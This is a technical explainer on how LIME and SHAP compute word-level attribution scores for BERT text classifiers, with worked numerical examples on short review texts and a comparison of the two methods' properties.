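# LIME and SHAP word scores for BERT: how they are computed and what they show

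## How does BERT classify a text, and what is a word-level score?

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, 2016) and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations, 2017) are methods for explaining a single prediction of a machine-learning model. On a text classifier, such as one that sorts customer reviews into complaints and praise, both methods remove words from the text, record how the classifier's output changes, and give each word a score. The score is positive if the word pushed the output towards a chosen class and negative if it pushed the output away.

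Researchers at Google released BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers) in 2018. It is an encoder, a model that takes in a whole text at once and turns it into vectors (lists of numbers). A small classifier on top uses these vectors to predict a label. Chatbots mostly use decoders, which produce text one piece at a time, each piece depending only on what came before. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) describe training the model in two stages. They first pre-trained it on about 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia, mainly by hiding some words and having the model predict them from the text on both sides. Then they fine-tuned a separate copy for each task on labelled examples, which took at most an hour on one of Google's specialised chips.

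### Encoder models in 2026

Large generative models can also classify texts, but encoders like BERT are still used, mainly because they are small and fast. In *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, Valdes Gonzalez (2026) fine-tuned BERT and two closely related encoders on four standard datasets of film reviews, news and encyclopedia entries, and prompted GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to do the same tasks. The encoders were about as accurate, often more so, at a tenth to a hundredth of the cost and delay. Stronger generative models have since replaced both GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the accuracy result may be out of date, though the cost difference is more likely to last.

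The encoder's advantage narrows when it is compared with a small decoder trained specifically to classify. In *Strands Decider*, Brooker (2026) compared a 2.6-billion-parameter encoder with a 2-billion-parameter classifier made from a decoder and saw no clear winner. Their accuracy was similar, and the encoder's median response time was about 35 milliseconds, against about 65 for the decoder, but the encoder's delay grew faster as the texts got longer.

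People typically use fast classifiers to flag spam, route requests, re-rank search results and check whether a generated answer is safe to display (Roitman, 2026, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*). Much of this work now happens around large generative models. Encoders find the documents that a chatbot draws on, filter the text for training new models, and serve as reward models, which score a model's outputs during training (Park, Lee and Kang, 2026, *UltraBERT*). theCUBE Research reported about 1.55 billion downloads over seven months for all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small, years-old encoder that people use to compare texts by meaning.

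Newer encoders include ModernBERT, which takes inputs of up to 8,192 tokens, and mmBERT, which covers more than 1,800 languages. Ettin's developers trained a suite of encoders and decoders on the same data to compare them. According to *NeoMME* (2026), the encoders did better at classification and retrieval and the decoders at generating text. On GLUE, a standard collection of English language tasks, the original BERT-base scores 84.7. In *ModernELECTRA*, Shtopko, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) reached 86.0 with a model of 31 million parameters, under a third of BERT-base's 110 million, and Park and colleagues reached 91.0 with a larger model. All of these models keep BERT's basic plan, so an explanation of BERT also applies to them with small changes.

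### From a text to a prediction

This example uses a one-line review of a phone app, "The scrolling is slow!", and a BERT classifier fine-tuned to separate complaints from praise. The numbers below are invented, but the steps are those of the real model.

The tokenizer first splits the text into word pieces from a fixed vocabulary of about 30,000. Common words stay whole, while rarer ones are split. In an example from *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020), "scrolling" becomes "scroll" and "##ing", where the two hash signs mark a piece that continues a word. The tokenizer also adds a special token, [CLS] (for "classification"), at the front and a separator at the end. Counting the exclamation mark as a word, the review has five words and eight tokens: [CLS], "the", "scroll", "##ing", "is", "slow", "!" and the separator. This mismatch complicates explanation because a reader wants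 a score for "scrolling", not for "##ing".

BERT then converts each token into a vector, which has 768 numbers in BERT-base. This starting vector is the sum of three vectors that represent the word piece, its position, and, when the input is a pair of sentences, which sentence it belongs to. The vector for "slow" doesn't yet contain any information about scrolling.

Mixing happens in the layers, of which BERT-base has twelve. The central operation in each is attention, which Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, write out in full. For every token the layer computes a query, a key and a value, all of them vectors. To update token *i*, it compares the query of *i* with the key of every token *j* in the text, itself included, and converts the results into weights α between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. The output for token *i* is the weighted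 average of the values:

s_i = α_i1·v_1 + α_i2·v_2 + … + α_in·v_n

Suppose that in one layer the [CLS] token gives a weight of 0.40 to "slow", 0.20 to "scroll", 0.05 to "##ing" and the remaining 0.35 to the other five tokens. Suppose each value has a single coordinate, which is 5 for "slow", 1 for "scroll" and 0 for the rest. The weighted average is 0.40 × 5 + 0.20 × 1 = 2.2. The layer adds this to the existing [CLS] vector and passes the sum through a small non-linear network. Each layer of BERT-base uses twelve sets of attention weights, called heads, in parallel. The averaging covers tokens in both directions, so each token's vector can include information from words before and after it.

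After the last layer only the vector of [CLS] matters for classification. Devlin and colleagues multiply it by a table of weights with one row per class, the classification head, and obtain one number per class, a logit. Say the logits for the review are 1.8 for complaint and −1.2 for praise. A function known as softmax turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the total:

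P(complaint) = e^1.8 / (e^1.8 + e^−1.2) = 6.05 / 6.35 ≈ 0.953

Much of the work on word scores uses a different scale, the log odds, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. With two classes, this is the difference of the logits, here 1.8 − (−1.2) = 3.0. Log odds of 0 mean an even chance, and positive values favour complaint. The scale has no upper limit, which makes it convenient for adding effects together. A step from 0 to 1 in log odds raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.73, while a step from 4 to 5 raises it only from 0.982 to 0.993. A word can therefore have a large effect on the log odds but barely change a probability that is already close to 1.

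### Why the weights do not name the words

Some older classifiers need no separate explanation method, because their weights show how much each word contributes. In the bag-of-words model that Raschka (2026) describes in *Language Models for Text Classification*, the input is a count for every word in the vocabulary, and logistic regression learns one weight for each word. If "slow" has a weight of 1.5 towards complaint and occurs twice, it adds 3.0 to the log odds. This model ignores word order, so "the dog bites the man" and "the man bites the dog" get the same prediction.

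BERT has no such list. The classification head for two classes contains 2 × 768 = 1,536 weights, but each applies to a coordinate of the [CLS] vector rather than to a word, and after twelve rounds of averaging, every coordinate may contain information from every token. The rest of the 110 million parameters determine how the model processes any sentence. They are the same for every text, so nobody can read from them how "slow" affected this one.

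Attention weights do not measure a word's effect, even though the model computes new ones for each text and they attach to tokens. In the example above, "scroll" has the second-largest single weight and a positive value, so it seems to support the complaint. Yet deleting "scrolling" would strengthen the signal if the comparisons between queries and keys stayed the same. The weights on the remaining tokens would still have to add up to 1, so the weight on "slow" would rise from 0.40 to 0.40 / 0.75 ≈ 0.53, and the average would rise from 2.2 to about 2.7. This example also covers only one head in one layer, and BERT-base has 144 heads in all.

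### What a word score is

One way to score a word is to change the text and measure how the output changes, without looking inside the model. The simplest version deletes the word and takes the difference between the two outputs. If "The scrolling is slow!" gets log odds of 3.0 and "The scrolling is!" gets 0.4, then "slow" has a score of 2.6.

Deleting one word at a time can give misleading scores when several words provide similar evidence. In "The scrolling is slow and laggy", either adjective alone may be enough for a confident prediction. Removing just one would then barely change the output, so neither would appear to matter. LIME and SHAP therefore run the classifier on perturbations, which are copies of the text with different combinations of words missing. LIME fits a simple linear model to the outputs, and SHAP is based on a word's average effect over all orders in which the words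 could be added. Five words allow 32 combinations of present and absent words, and twenty allow over a million, so for longer texts both methods use only a sample of the combinations.

What comes out is an additive explanation, which approximates the classifier's output f by a constant plus one score φ for each word present:

f(text) ≈ φ_0 + φ_1 + φ_2 + … + φ_n

For the review, the constant might be −0.5 and the scores 0.0 for "the", 0.4 for "scrolling", 0.1 for "is", 2.6 for "slow" and 0.4 for the exclamation mark. Together with the constant, the scores add up to 3.0. Leemann and colleagues point out that such scores amount to a prediction that removing a word with score φ should lower the model's output by φ. This prediction has to be tested on the model.

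The explanation is local, meaning that it concerns one prediction on one input. "Slow" scores 2.6 in this review, but the same classifier might give it a score near zero in "a slow, lovely film". The explanation is also post-hoc, meaning that it is computed after training and leaves the model unchanged. It needs only query access, so the same code works for BERT, a bag-of-words model or a commercial service, as long as the service returns a number for each class and not just a label. Valdes Gonzalez notes that fine-tuned encoders return these numbers, while many interfaces to large generative models do not.

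Gradient scores measure how fast the output changes as a token's input vector changes slightly. Attention scores come from tracing the attention weights back through the layers. Both methods need access to the model's internals, but they avoid the hundreds or thousands of queries that removing words can take.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, class all of these methods as attribution, which means splitting one prediction into contributions from its inputs. Their main conclusion is that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method". For LIME and SHAP on text, an obvious assumption is the removal rule, which either deletes a word or replaces it with BERT's placeholder token [MASK] or some other word. Sarpong and Commey also warn against reading attributions causally without further assumptions. The score for "slow" describes the classifier, so it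 doesn't show that slow scrolling made the customer write.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

The scores for the review look sensible because "slow" is the word a person would pick. Researchers call this agreement with human judgement plausibility. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model does, and an explanation can have either property without the other.

Suppose that in the training data nearly all complaints ended with an exclamation mark and hardly any praise did. The classifier could then learn to rely on the punctuation, a shortcut that works on the training data but fails on complaints without an exclamation mark. Deleting "slow" from the review lowers the log odds only from 3.0 to 2.7, which is still a 94% probability of complaint. Deleting the exclamation mark instead lowers them to 0.3, or 57%. An explanation that gives "slow" a score of 2.6 and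 the exclamation mark 0.4 is therefore plausible but unfaithful. Most readers would find a score of 2.7 for the exclamation mark absurd, but it is far closer to what the classifier does, and it would let a developer spot the shortcut before the system is used with real customers.

Asking people whether the highlighted words make sense therefore cannot establish faithfulness, and may even favor an explanation that hides a fault. Wu and Ong (2021), in *On Explaining Your Explanations of BERT*, both inspected and tested word scores from gradient and attention methods on sentiment classifiers. The scores from tracing attention seemed to fall on irrelevant words, and deleting words in order of those scores reduced accuracy about as little as deleting words at random. Inspection and testing agreed in this case, but the punctuation example shows that they don't always. LIME and SHAP have some advantage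 because their scores come from the classifier's own outputs on altered texts. Their scores can still be unfaithful if the sample of altered texts is too small, or if no sum of word scores fits those outputs well.

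## How does LIME compute word scores from BERT's outputs?

LIME explains a prediction by fitting a small linear model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the text. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), two years before BERT, and tried it on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism. The classifier got 94% of held-out posts right, but LIME's scores showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, 99% of them from the atheism group.

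LIME is still popular because it works with any classifier and is faster than exact SHAP, according to *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026).

### Removing words at random

LIME first turns the text into a presence vector, a list with one entry per distinct word. An entry is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is missing, so the original text's vector is all ones. The standard Python library finds the words by splitting the text at every character that is not a letter, a digit or an underscore. "The scrolling is slow!" therefore has four words. Punctuation does not count as a word, so it stays in every altered copy of the text. The altered messages in *LIME with code*, a blog post that runs the library step by step, show this. With these settings, LIME therefore cannot show whether a classifier relies on exclamation marks. The same rule splits "doesn't" into "doesn" and "t", so some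 copies keep only half of the negation.

To make an altered copy of a text with *d* distinct words, LIME draws a whole number *s* between 1 and *d*, each equally likely, then removes *s* words at random. Drawing the number first keeps some copies close to the original. For a text with twenty distinct words, one copy in ten lacks only one or two words. If LIME instead removed each word with probability 1/2, only about one copy in 5,000 would lack two words or fewer.

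The LIME library makes 5,000 copies of the text by default, counting the unaltered original as the first. BERT classifies all of them, and LIME records the output for the class that the user wants to explain. If the text is short, BERT classifies the same few variants repeatedly. ferret, a Python library for explaining transformer models, therefore sets the number of copies to the square of the number of tokens, up to 5,000. *LIME to Inspect Image & Text Classification*, a tutorial for the Captum library, uses every combination when there are few parts to remove. For example, an image with four segments has 16 combinations.

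### Repeated words and the mask string

LIME's default treatment of text dates from classifiers that ignored word order. Its *bow* ("bag of words") setting, which is on by default, deletes every occurrence of a word together and gives the word one score for the whole text. In "a good cast in a film that is not good", the two uses of "good" probably have opposite effects on a sentiment classifier, but LIME would delete both and report a single score. Deletion also shifts later words to earlier positions, so BERT gives them different position vectors.

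The documentation recommends turning *bow* off only for classifiers that use word order, as BERT does. With *bow* off, LIME scores each occurrence of a word separately and replaces removed words with a mask string instead of deleting them. The remaining words keep their order, but the default mask string, "UNKWORDZ", is an invented word that BERT's tokenizer splits into several meaningless pieces. A user can set the mask string to BERT's own placeholder, [MASK].

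Libraries that wrap LIME for transformers make these choices for the user. DIANNA's *Source code for lime_text* turns *bow* off by default and lets the model's own tokenizer split the text. In ferret, LIME works on token IDs and uses the model's mask token in place of "UNKWORDZ". The scores then belong to word pieces, so "scroll" and "##ing" each get one. ferret's code also allows LIME to mask [CLS] and the separator in some copies, then sets the scores of these two tokens to zero. According to a comment in the code, masking tokens and removing them give different results. Two people who report using "LIME on BERT" may therefore have given the model quite different texts. Neither kind of text looks much like the texts BERT learned from, an objection to LIME that Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) raise in *LIME-LLM*.

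### Weighting the copies and fitting the scores

A copy that lacks most of its words says little about the original, so LIME gives it less weight. The weight π depends on the cosine distance *D* between the presence vectors of the copy and the original:

π = exp(−D² / 2ν²), where D = 1 − √(1 − s/d)

The second formula comes from *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2021). It makes the weight depend only on the share of words removed, so removing "not", even if that reverses the meaning, lowers a copy's weight no more than removing "the".

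The kernel width ν sets how fast the weights fall with distance. The library multiplies distances by 100 and has a default width of 25, which is equivalent to ν = 0.25. (Mihaila and colleagues give the default as 0.75, but in the documentation that number is part of the rule for tabular data.) In *LIME with code*, a message of 51 distinct words yields one copy with 47 words left and a weight of 0.99, one with 18 left and a weight of 0.27, and one with two left and a weight of 0.006. A copy that has lost half its words still has a weight of 0.50, so "local" in LIME's name covers a rather wide range of copies.

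LIME then looks for the constant φ_0 and the word scores φ_1 to φ_d that best reproduce BERT's outputs. If y_i is the output for copy *i*, and z_ij is 1 when copy *i* contains word *j* and 0 otherwise, the scores minimise

Σ_i π_i · (y_i − φ_0 − φ_1·z_i1 − … − φ_d·z_id)² + λ · (φ_1² + … + φ_d²)

The first part is a weighted sum of squared errors, and the second penalizes large scores, which makes this a ridge regression. The library sets λ to 1. Mardaoui and Garreau point out that with 5,000 copies and a few dozen words, the first part is so much larger that one can treat λ as zero. The fitted linear model is the surrogate model, and its coefficients are the word scores.

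Readers cannot take in hundreds of scores, so LIME usually reports only the top *K* words. Ribeiro and colleagues chose these words with the lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero, and then refitted the surrogate with those words alone. In the LIME library, the selection method depends on *K*, which is 10 by default. If *K* is above 6, the library fits the surrogate to all the words and keeps those with the largest scores, positive or negative. If *K* is 6 or less, it starts with no words and adds them one at a time. Either way, it then refits the surrogate with only the chosen words, so a word's score can depend on how many words the user asked for.

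### A worked example with three words

In this example with invented numbers, the text is "not good film" and a sentiment classifier outputs the log odds of "positive". The output is +2 for "good" alone, −1 for "not" alone, and −2 for the two together, because "not" reverses the praise. Including "film" never changes the output.

A three-word text has eight possible versions. LIME removes one, two or three words with equal probability, so the empty text makes up a third of the copies, and each version with one or two words makes up a ninth. The full text appears only once, as the first of the 5,000 copies.

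| Words present | Log odds from the classifier | Share of copies | Default weight | Surrogate, equal weights | Surrogate, default weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1/3 | 0.0003 | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| not | −1 | 1/9 | 0.24 | −1.83 | −1.76 |
| good | +2 | 1/9 | 0.24 | 1.17 | 1.24 |
| film | 0 | 1/9 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1.52 |
| not, good | −2 | 1/9 | 0.76 | −0.83 | −1.52 |
| not, film | −1 | 1/9 | 0.76 | −1.33 | −1.24 |
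| good, film | +2 | 1/9 | 0.76 | 1.67 | 1.76 |
| not, good, film | −2 | one copy | 1 | −0.33 | −1.00 |

The surrogate columns follow from these scores, which are the values LIME approaches when the number of copies is very large:

| | Constant | not | good | film |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.17 | −2.00 | +1.00 | +0.50 |
| Default weights | 0.99 | −2.76 | +0.24 | +0.53 |

The equal-weight scores are easy to check by hand because, with three words, each score happens to equal the average output of the copies that contain the word minus the average of those that don't. The copies with "not" have log odds of −2, −1 and −1, which average −4/3. The copies without it have log odds of +2, +2 and 0, plus the empty text, which has log odds of 0 and counts three times, so they average 4/6 = 2/3. The score for "not" is therefore −4/3 − 2/3 = −2.

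Both rows show "not" as the main reason for the negative prediction. However, with the default weights, the surrogate predicts about −1.0 for the full text, while the classifier gives −2. LIME is meant to explain this −2 prediction, but the full text is only one of 5,000 copies in the fit, and the fit doesn't require the surrogate to match the classifier on it.

A surrogate can fit well overall and still have such a gap. The library returns R², the share of the weighted variation in the outputs that the surrogate reproduces, which is 0.86 here. It also returns the surrogate's prediction for the original text, which can be compared with the classifier's output without extra work. Ribeiro and colleagues recommended measuring the surrogate's fit and showing it to the user, since a classifier may be so nonlinear that no linear explanation of it is faithful.

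The score of "good" also differs from the effect of deleting the word. Removing "good" from the full text raises the log odds from −2 to −1, so the word makes this prediction more negative. LIME still gives it a positive score, +0.24, because most of LIME's copies that contain "good" lack "not".

### Why "film" gets a score

"Film" has no effect on any of the eight outputs, yet with the default weights it scores higher than "good". Two features of the method together cause this. Sampling error plays no part, because the table gives the scores for an unlimited number of copies.

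A linear surrogate has no way to express that "not" and "good" mean something different in combination. One can write the classifier's log odds exactly as

f = −z_not + 2·z_good − 3·z_not·z_good

The last term applies only if both words are present. The surrogate has to spread its effect over the separate words and the constant.

The sampling then makes "film" look informative. Every random copy lacks at least one word, so "not" and "good" can occur together only when "film" is missing. The copies without "film" therefore include the very negative "not good", while "not good film", which would have balanced it, appears just once. With equal weights, the copies with "film" average +1/3 and the copies without it average −1/6. The difference is 0.5, so the regression gives "film" a positive score.

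Changing the sampling confirms this. If LIME sampled all eight versions equally often and weighted them equally, the scores would be −2.5 for "not", +0.5 for "good" and exactly 0 for "film". SHAP is based on Shapley values, which are always zero for a word that never changes the output.

A limit on the number of words makes the problem worse. Suppose a user asks for the top two words with the default weights. The library first adds "not", which improves the fit most. It then adds "film", because "good" hardly improves the fit once "not" is in the surrogate. The explanation would list "not" (−2.90) and "film" (+0.38) but omit "good", the word that "not" reverses.

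One remedy is to give the surrogate more features. In *black box text classifiers*, a tutorial for ELI5, another explanation library, the linear model has coefficients for pairs of neighbouring words as well as for single words, so "not good" can have its own score. Each such addition increases the number of possible scores and makes the explanation harder to read.

### What the scores approach as the sample grows

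Mardaoui and Garreau derived closed-form expressions for LIME's scores for text. They proved that, as the number of copies increases, the scores approach fixed values that depend only on the classifier, the text and the kernel width. Their guarantee doesn't help much in choosing a sample size, because the number of copies required grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words. In their experiments, the scores from the default 5,000 copies were usually close to the predicted values. Scores still differ between runs, which is a separate problem from the one with "film".

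Writing E for the average over LIME's random copies, the limit for word *j* is

φ_j = (1/c) · { σ_1·E[π·f] + σ_2·E[π·z_j·f] + σ_3·Σ_(k≠j) E[π·z_k·f] }

The constants c, σ_1, σ_2 and σ_3 depend only on the number of distinct words and the kernel width, and the classifier enters only through the averages. The formula thus compares the output when word *j* is present with the output in general and with the output when other words are present. For three words and equal weights it shrinks to

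φ_j = 4.5·E[z_j·f] − 1.5·E[f]

In the example, E[f] is 0 because the outputs for the pairs add up to −1 and those for the single words add up to +1. For "film", E[z_j·f] is (−1 + 2 + 0)/9 = 1/9, and multiplying this by 4.5 gives the 0.5 in the table.

Mardaoui and Garreau wrote their analysis for classifiers that take word frequencies as input. The algebra also holds for BERT as long as the text and the removal rule stay fixed, because each combination of words then produces exactly one output.

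#### Linearity and word-presence rules

The formula is linear in the classifier, so if a classifier's output is the sum of two functions, each word's LIME score is the sum of its scores for those functions. One can therefore explain a complicated classifier by splitting its output into a sum of functions, computing the scores for each and adding them.

The simplest piece is a rule that outputs 1 if a certain word is present and 0 otherwise. LIME correctly gives that word a score of exactly 1 and every other word 0. For a rule that requires several words, Mardaoui and Garreau showed that those words get clearly larger scores than the rest. In a long text with a wide kernel, LIME gives each required word about 0.5 if the rule requires two words and about 0.3 if it requires three.

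The terms of the "not good film" classifier are rules of this kind. With equal weights, the rule "both *not* and *good* are present" gives 1/3 to each of these words and −1/6 to "film". Multiplying these values by −3 and adding the single-word terms gives the same scores as before: −1 − 1 = −2 for "not", 2 − 1 = +1 for "good" and +0.5 for "film".

The same calculation shows that the false score for "film" shrinks as the text gets longer. With equal weights and *d* distinct words, a two-word rule gives each uninvolved word a score of −1/(d(d − 1)). In a twenty-word text with the same dependence between "not" and "good", "film" would get 3/380, or about 0.008, and the default weights also keep its score below 0.01. For one interaction between two words, the false score is therefore a serious problem in headlines, search queries and very short reviews, but negligible in a paragraph. BERT's outputs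 may contain many interactions, however, and we can't assume that all their side effects cancel.

An earlier analysis proved that, for tabular data, LIME gives a score of zero to any input the model ignores. Mardaoui and Garreau reported that they could not prove this for text. "Not good film" is a counterexample, so no general proof is possible.

They also ran LIME 100 times on a restaurant review with 35 distinct words. The classifier returned 1 if the review contained "food" or contained both "about" and "everything". The scores clustered around the theoretical values. "Food" scored well above the other words, and the words the classifier didn't use scored near zero.

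#### Wide kernels and linear models

If the kernel is wide, all the weights are close to 1. For a text with many distinct words, the formula then simplifies to

φ_j ≈ 3 · { E[f | word j present] − (1/d)·Σ_k E[f | word k present] }

A word scores highly if the output is higher when that word is present than when a typical word is present. The factor of 3 corrects for the way LIME removes words. Copies that contain one word tend to have fewer words removed, so they contain any other given word about two thirds of the time. If a rule outputs 1 when a certain word is present and 0 otherwise, the difference in the brackets for that word is about 1 − 2/3 = 1/3, and multiplying by 3 gives it a score of 1. The approximation fails for very short texts. In the three-word example, it would give "not" a score of about −3.7 instead of −2.

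LIME also works well for linear classifiers. If a classifier adds up fixed weights for the words present, linearity implies that LIME recovers those weights exactly. Mardaoui and Garreau studied a harder case in which the inputs are TF-IDF values, which are word counts weighted toward rare words, scaled so that the vector has length 1. Removing some words then increases the values of the others. They found that each score is about 1.36 times the word's coefficient multiplied by its TF-IDF value. Because this factor is the same for every word, LIME still ranks the words correctly.

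These results show that LIME meets a minimum standard, since it produces sensible explanations for models that, unlike BERT, are simple enough to understand without it.

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, took a step in BERT's direction by applying the closed form to a classifier with a single layer of attention. For a long text and one attention head, the score of a word is roughly

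φ ≈ 1.5 · W · (α·v − α_UNK·v_UNK)

Here α is the attention weight that [CLS] gives the word, v is the word's value vector and W holds the weights of the final layer. The subscript UNK marks quantities for the unknown-word token, which replaces removed words. A word with a large attention weight gets a score near zero if the final layer cancels its value vector. This is an advantage over reading the attention weights directly. The score is also zero if the replacement has the same effect as the word, so a LIME score measures a word *relative to its replacement*. Using [MASK] instead of the unknown-word token would change the second term and therefore all the scores. The predictions matched the output of the standard library well, but BERT-base has twelve layers, and Lopardo and colleagues caution that approximation errors could build up over several layers.

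### Probabilities in place of log odds

The worked example used log odds to keep the arithmetic simple, but LIME normally fits probabilities. Ribeiro and colleagues define the model's output as a probability, the library's documentation specifies a function that returns probabilities, and ferret applies softmax to BERT's logits and passes the resulting probabilities to LIME.

When the surrogate is fitted to probabilities, each score is a change in probability. For "not good film", BERT's probability of "positive" is 0.12, and the default weights yield scores of −0.54 for "not", +0.07 for "good" and +0.09 for "film". The score for "not" means that the word lowers the surrogate's predicted probability by 54 percentage points, which is easier to explain to a layperson than a change in log odds. The surrogate predicts 0.30 for the full text, well above BERT's 0.12. A linear surrogate can also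 predict probabilities below 0 or above 1.

The more important change comes from the probability scale, which flattens out near 0 and 1. Suppose a second classifier's log odds are 4 higher for every version of the text. If LIME fits its linear model to the log odds, the three word scores stay the same, because the model's constant term absorbs the 4. If LIME fits the model to the probabilities, the scores become −0.08 for "not", −0.04 for "good" and +0.02 for "film". These scores are much smaller because every probability lies between 0.88 and 1, and the score for "good" has also changed sign.

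This happens because adding "good" to an empty text raises the log odds from 4 to 6, which moves the probability only from 0.98 to nearly 1. Adding "good" after "not" lowers the log odds from 3 to 2, and the probability falls from 0.95 to 0.88. On the probability scale, which flattens near 1, the decrease is larger than the increase. Both sets of scores are valid, but they measure effects on different outputs of the same classifier, so a reader has to know which output LIME fitted before comparing scores across texts or with another method.

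Fine-tuned BERT classifiers often give probabilities very close to 0 or 1, so it matters in practice whether LIME fits the probabilities or the logits. When LIME fits the probabilities, small scores on a confident prediction may mean that no word matters much, or that several words are each enough to keep the probability near 0 or 1. Fitting the logits or log odds avoids compressing differences near these limits. Captum's tutorial fits the logits, which are the raw outputs of its image classifier.

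With more than two classes, LIME explains each class separately, using the same copies of the text. If LIME keeps every word in each explanation, a word's scores over all the classes add up to zero. This is because the scores are linear in the probabilities, the probabilities always add up to 1, and LIME gives every word a score of zero when the output is constant. With two classes, the scores for "negative" are therefore those for "positive" with the signs reversed. A word can get a negative score for one of twenty topics just because it raises the probability of another, so it helps to look at the scores for the two or three most likely classes together.

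## How does SHAP divide a prediction among the words?

SHAP scores words with the Shapley value, a rule that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a group's earnings among its members. The members join one at a time, and each receives the amount by which their joining changes the group's earnings. This amount can depend on who has already joined, so the rule averages it over all possible orders. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) applied the rule to machine-learning models, with the inputs as the members and the output as the earnings. For a text classifier, the members are words or word pieces.

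### Averaging over orders

The rule requires a value function v(S), which is the model's output when only the words in the set S are present. If N is the set of all M words in the text, v(N) is the ordinary prediction and v(∅) is the output with every word missing. For "not good film", the three-word example used for LIME, v is in log odds. It is 0 for the empty text, +2 for "good" alone, −1 for "not" alone and −2 for "not" and "good" together. Adding "film" never changes the output.

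The Shapley value of word *i* is

φ_i = Σ_(S ⊆ N∖{i}) [ |S|! · (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The second bracket is the effect of adding word *i* to a set S that lacks it. The first is the share of orders in which exactly the words in S come before *i*. There are |S|! ways to arrange the words before it and (M − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange those after it, out of M! orders in all. With three words, this share is 1/3 if S is empty, 1/6 if it has one word and 1/3 if it has two. The score for "good" is therefore

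1/3 × 2 + 1/6 × (−1) + 1/6 × 2 + 1/3 × (−1) = +0.5

With so few words, one can also list all six orders:

| Order in which the words enter | not | good | film |
|---|---|---|---|
| not, good, film | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| not, film, good | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| film, not, good | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| good, not, film | −4 | +2 | 0 |
| good, film, not | −4 | +2 | 0 |
| film, good, not | −4 | +2 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −2.5 | +0.5 | 0 |

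"Good" adds 2 to the log odds if it enters before "not", because it is then plain praise. If it enters after "not", it lowers the log odds by 1. Each case covers half of the orders, so the average is +0.5. Every row adds up to −2, the classifier's output for the full text, and so do the words' averages.

A shortcut gives the same scores. The classifier adds −1 to the log odds for "not", +2 for "good" and a further −3 if both are present. The Shapley value gives each word its own term plus half of the −3, so "not" gets −1 − 1.5 = −2.5 and "good" gets 2 − 1.5 = +0.5.

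### Why deleting "good" gives the opposite sign

The leave-one-out score of a word is the full text's output minus the output without that word. This score is −2 − 2 = −4 for "not", −2 − (−1) = −1 for "good" and 0 for "film". So "good" has a negative leave-one-out score and a positive Shapley value, although both come from the same eight outputs.

The leave-one-out score shows what happens to the prediction if the reviewer deletes one word from the actual text. Because that text contains "not", the word "good" makes the prediction more negative. The Shapley value also includes the cases in which "not" is absent and "good" is praise. It is useful for dividing the whole prediction among the words, but it doesn't predict the effect of any single edit.

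Leave-one-out scores don't generally add up to the prediction. Here they add up to −5, because the scores for "not" and "good" each include the full −3 of their interaction. When words duplicate each other, as in "slow and laggy", the scores understate their combined effect. If either adjective alone raises the log odds of a complaint from 0 to 3 and adding the other changes nothing, both get a leave-one-out score of 0. Their Shapley values are 1.5 each, since each of them enters first in half of the orders.

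### Local accuracy, missingness and consistency

Lundberg and Lee justify the Shapley value by three properties they want an additive explanation to have. One is local accuracy, which means that the constant and the word scores add up exactly to the model's output for the original text. Another is missingness, which means that an input absent from the original gets a score of zero. Text explanations meet this requirement automatically because they list only words that occur in the text.

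Consistency requires that if a word's effect in a second model is at least as large as in the first, whatever other words are present, its score must not be lower in the second. Suppose a developer retrains the classifier so that "not good" gets −1 instead of −2. Adding "good" after "not" then has an effect of 0 rather than −1, and adding it before "not" still has an effect of +2. The Shapley value of "good" therefore rises from +0.5 to +1.

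LIME's scores for "not good film" violate two of these properties. With the default weights, the surrogate gives about −1.0 for the full text instead of −2, so local accuracy fails. Consistency also fails, because LIME gives "film" a score of +0.53 for this classifier and 0 for one without the interaction between "not" and "good". The word has no effect in either classifier, so its score should be the same in both.

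Lundberg and Lee also compared the methods with human judgement. They gave 30 online participants a simple rule for a sickness score: 5 if a patient has only one of fever and cough, 2 if the patient has both, and 0 if the patient has neither. The participants then divided a score of 2 between the two symptoms. As with "good", the sign of a symptom's effect depends on the order in which the symptoms are added. A symptom contributes +5 if it comes first and −3 if it comes second, which averages to +1. The participants' answers agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME. This is evidence that SHAP's scores are plausible to people who know the whole rule, but it doesn't show whether they are faithful to a model like BERT.

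### What the uniqueness theorem fixes

The Shapley value is the only additive explanation that has all three properties and also satisfies symmetry, which requires that two words with the same effect in every context get the same score. Lundberg and Lee's main theorem leaves symmetry out. They took the result from a 1985 proof by the economist Peyton Young, who assumed symmetry, but they call that assumption redundant. Without it, other ways of scoring the words also have the three properties. For example, one could score each word by its effect when the words enter from left to right, using only the first row of the table above. The scores would be −1, −1 and 0. They add up to −2, and they can't violate consistency, because each score is the word's effect in one fixed context.

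The theorem holds "for a given simplified input mapping", meaning a fixed choice of what the model receives when words are missing. This choice determines v, and the theorem does not specify it. BERT has no built-in way to represent an absent word, so each stand-in for a missing word defines a different v, with its own unique Shapley values.

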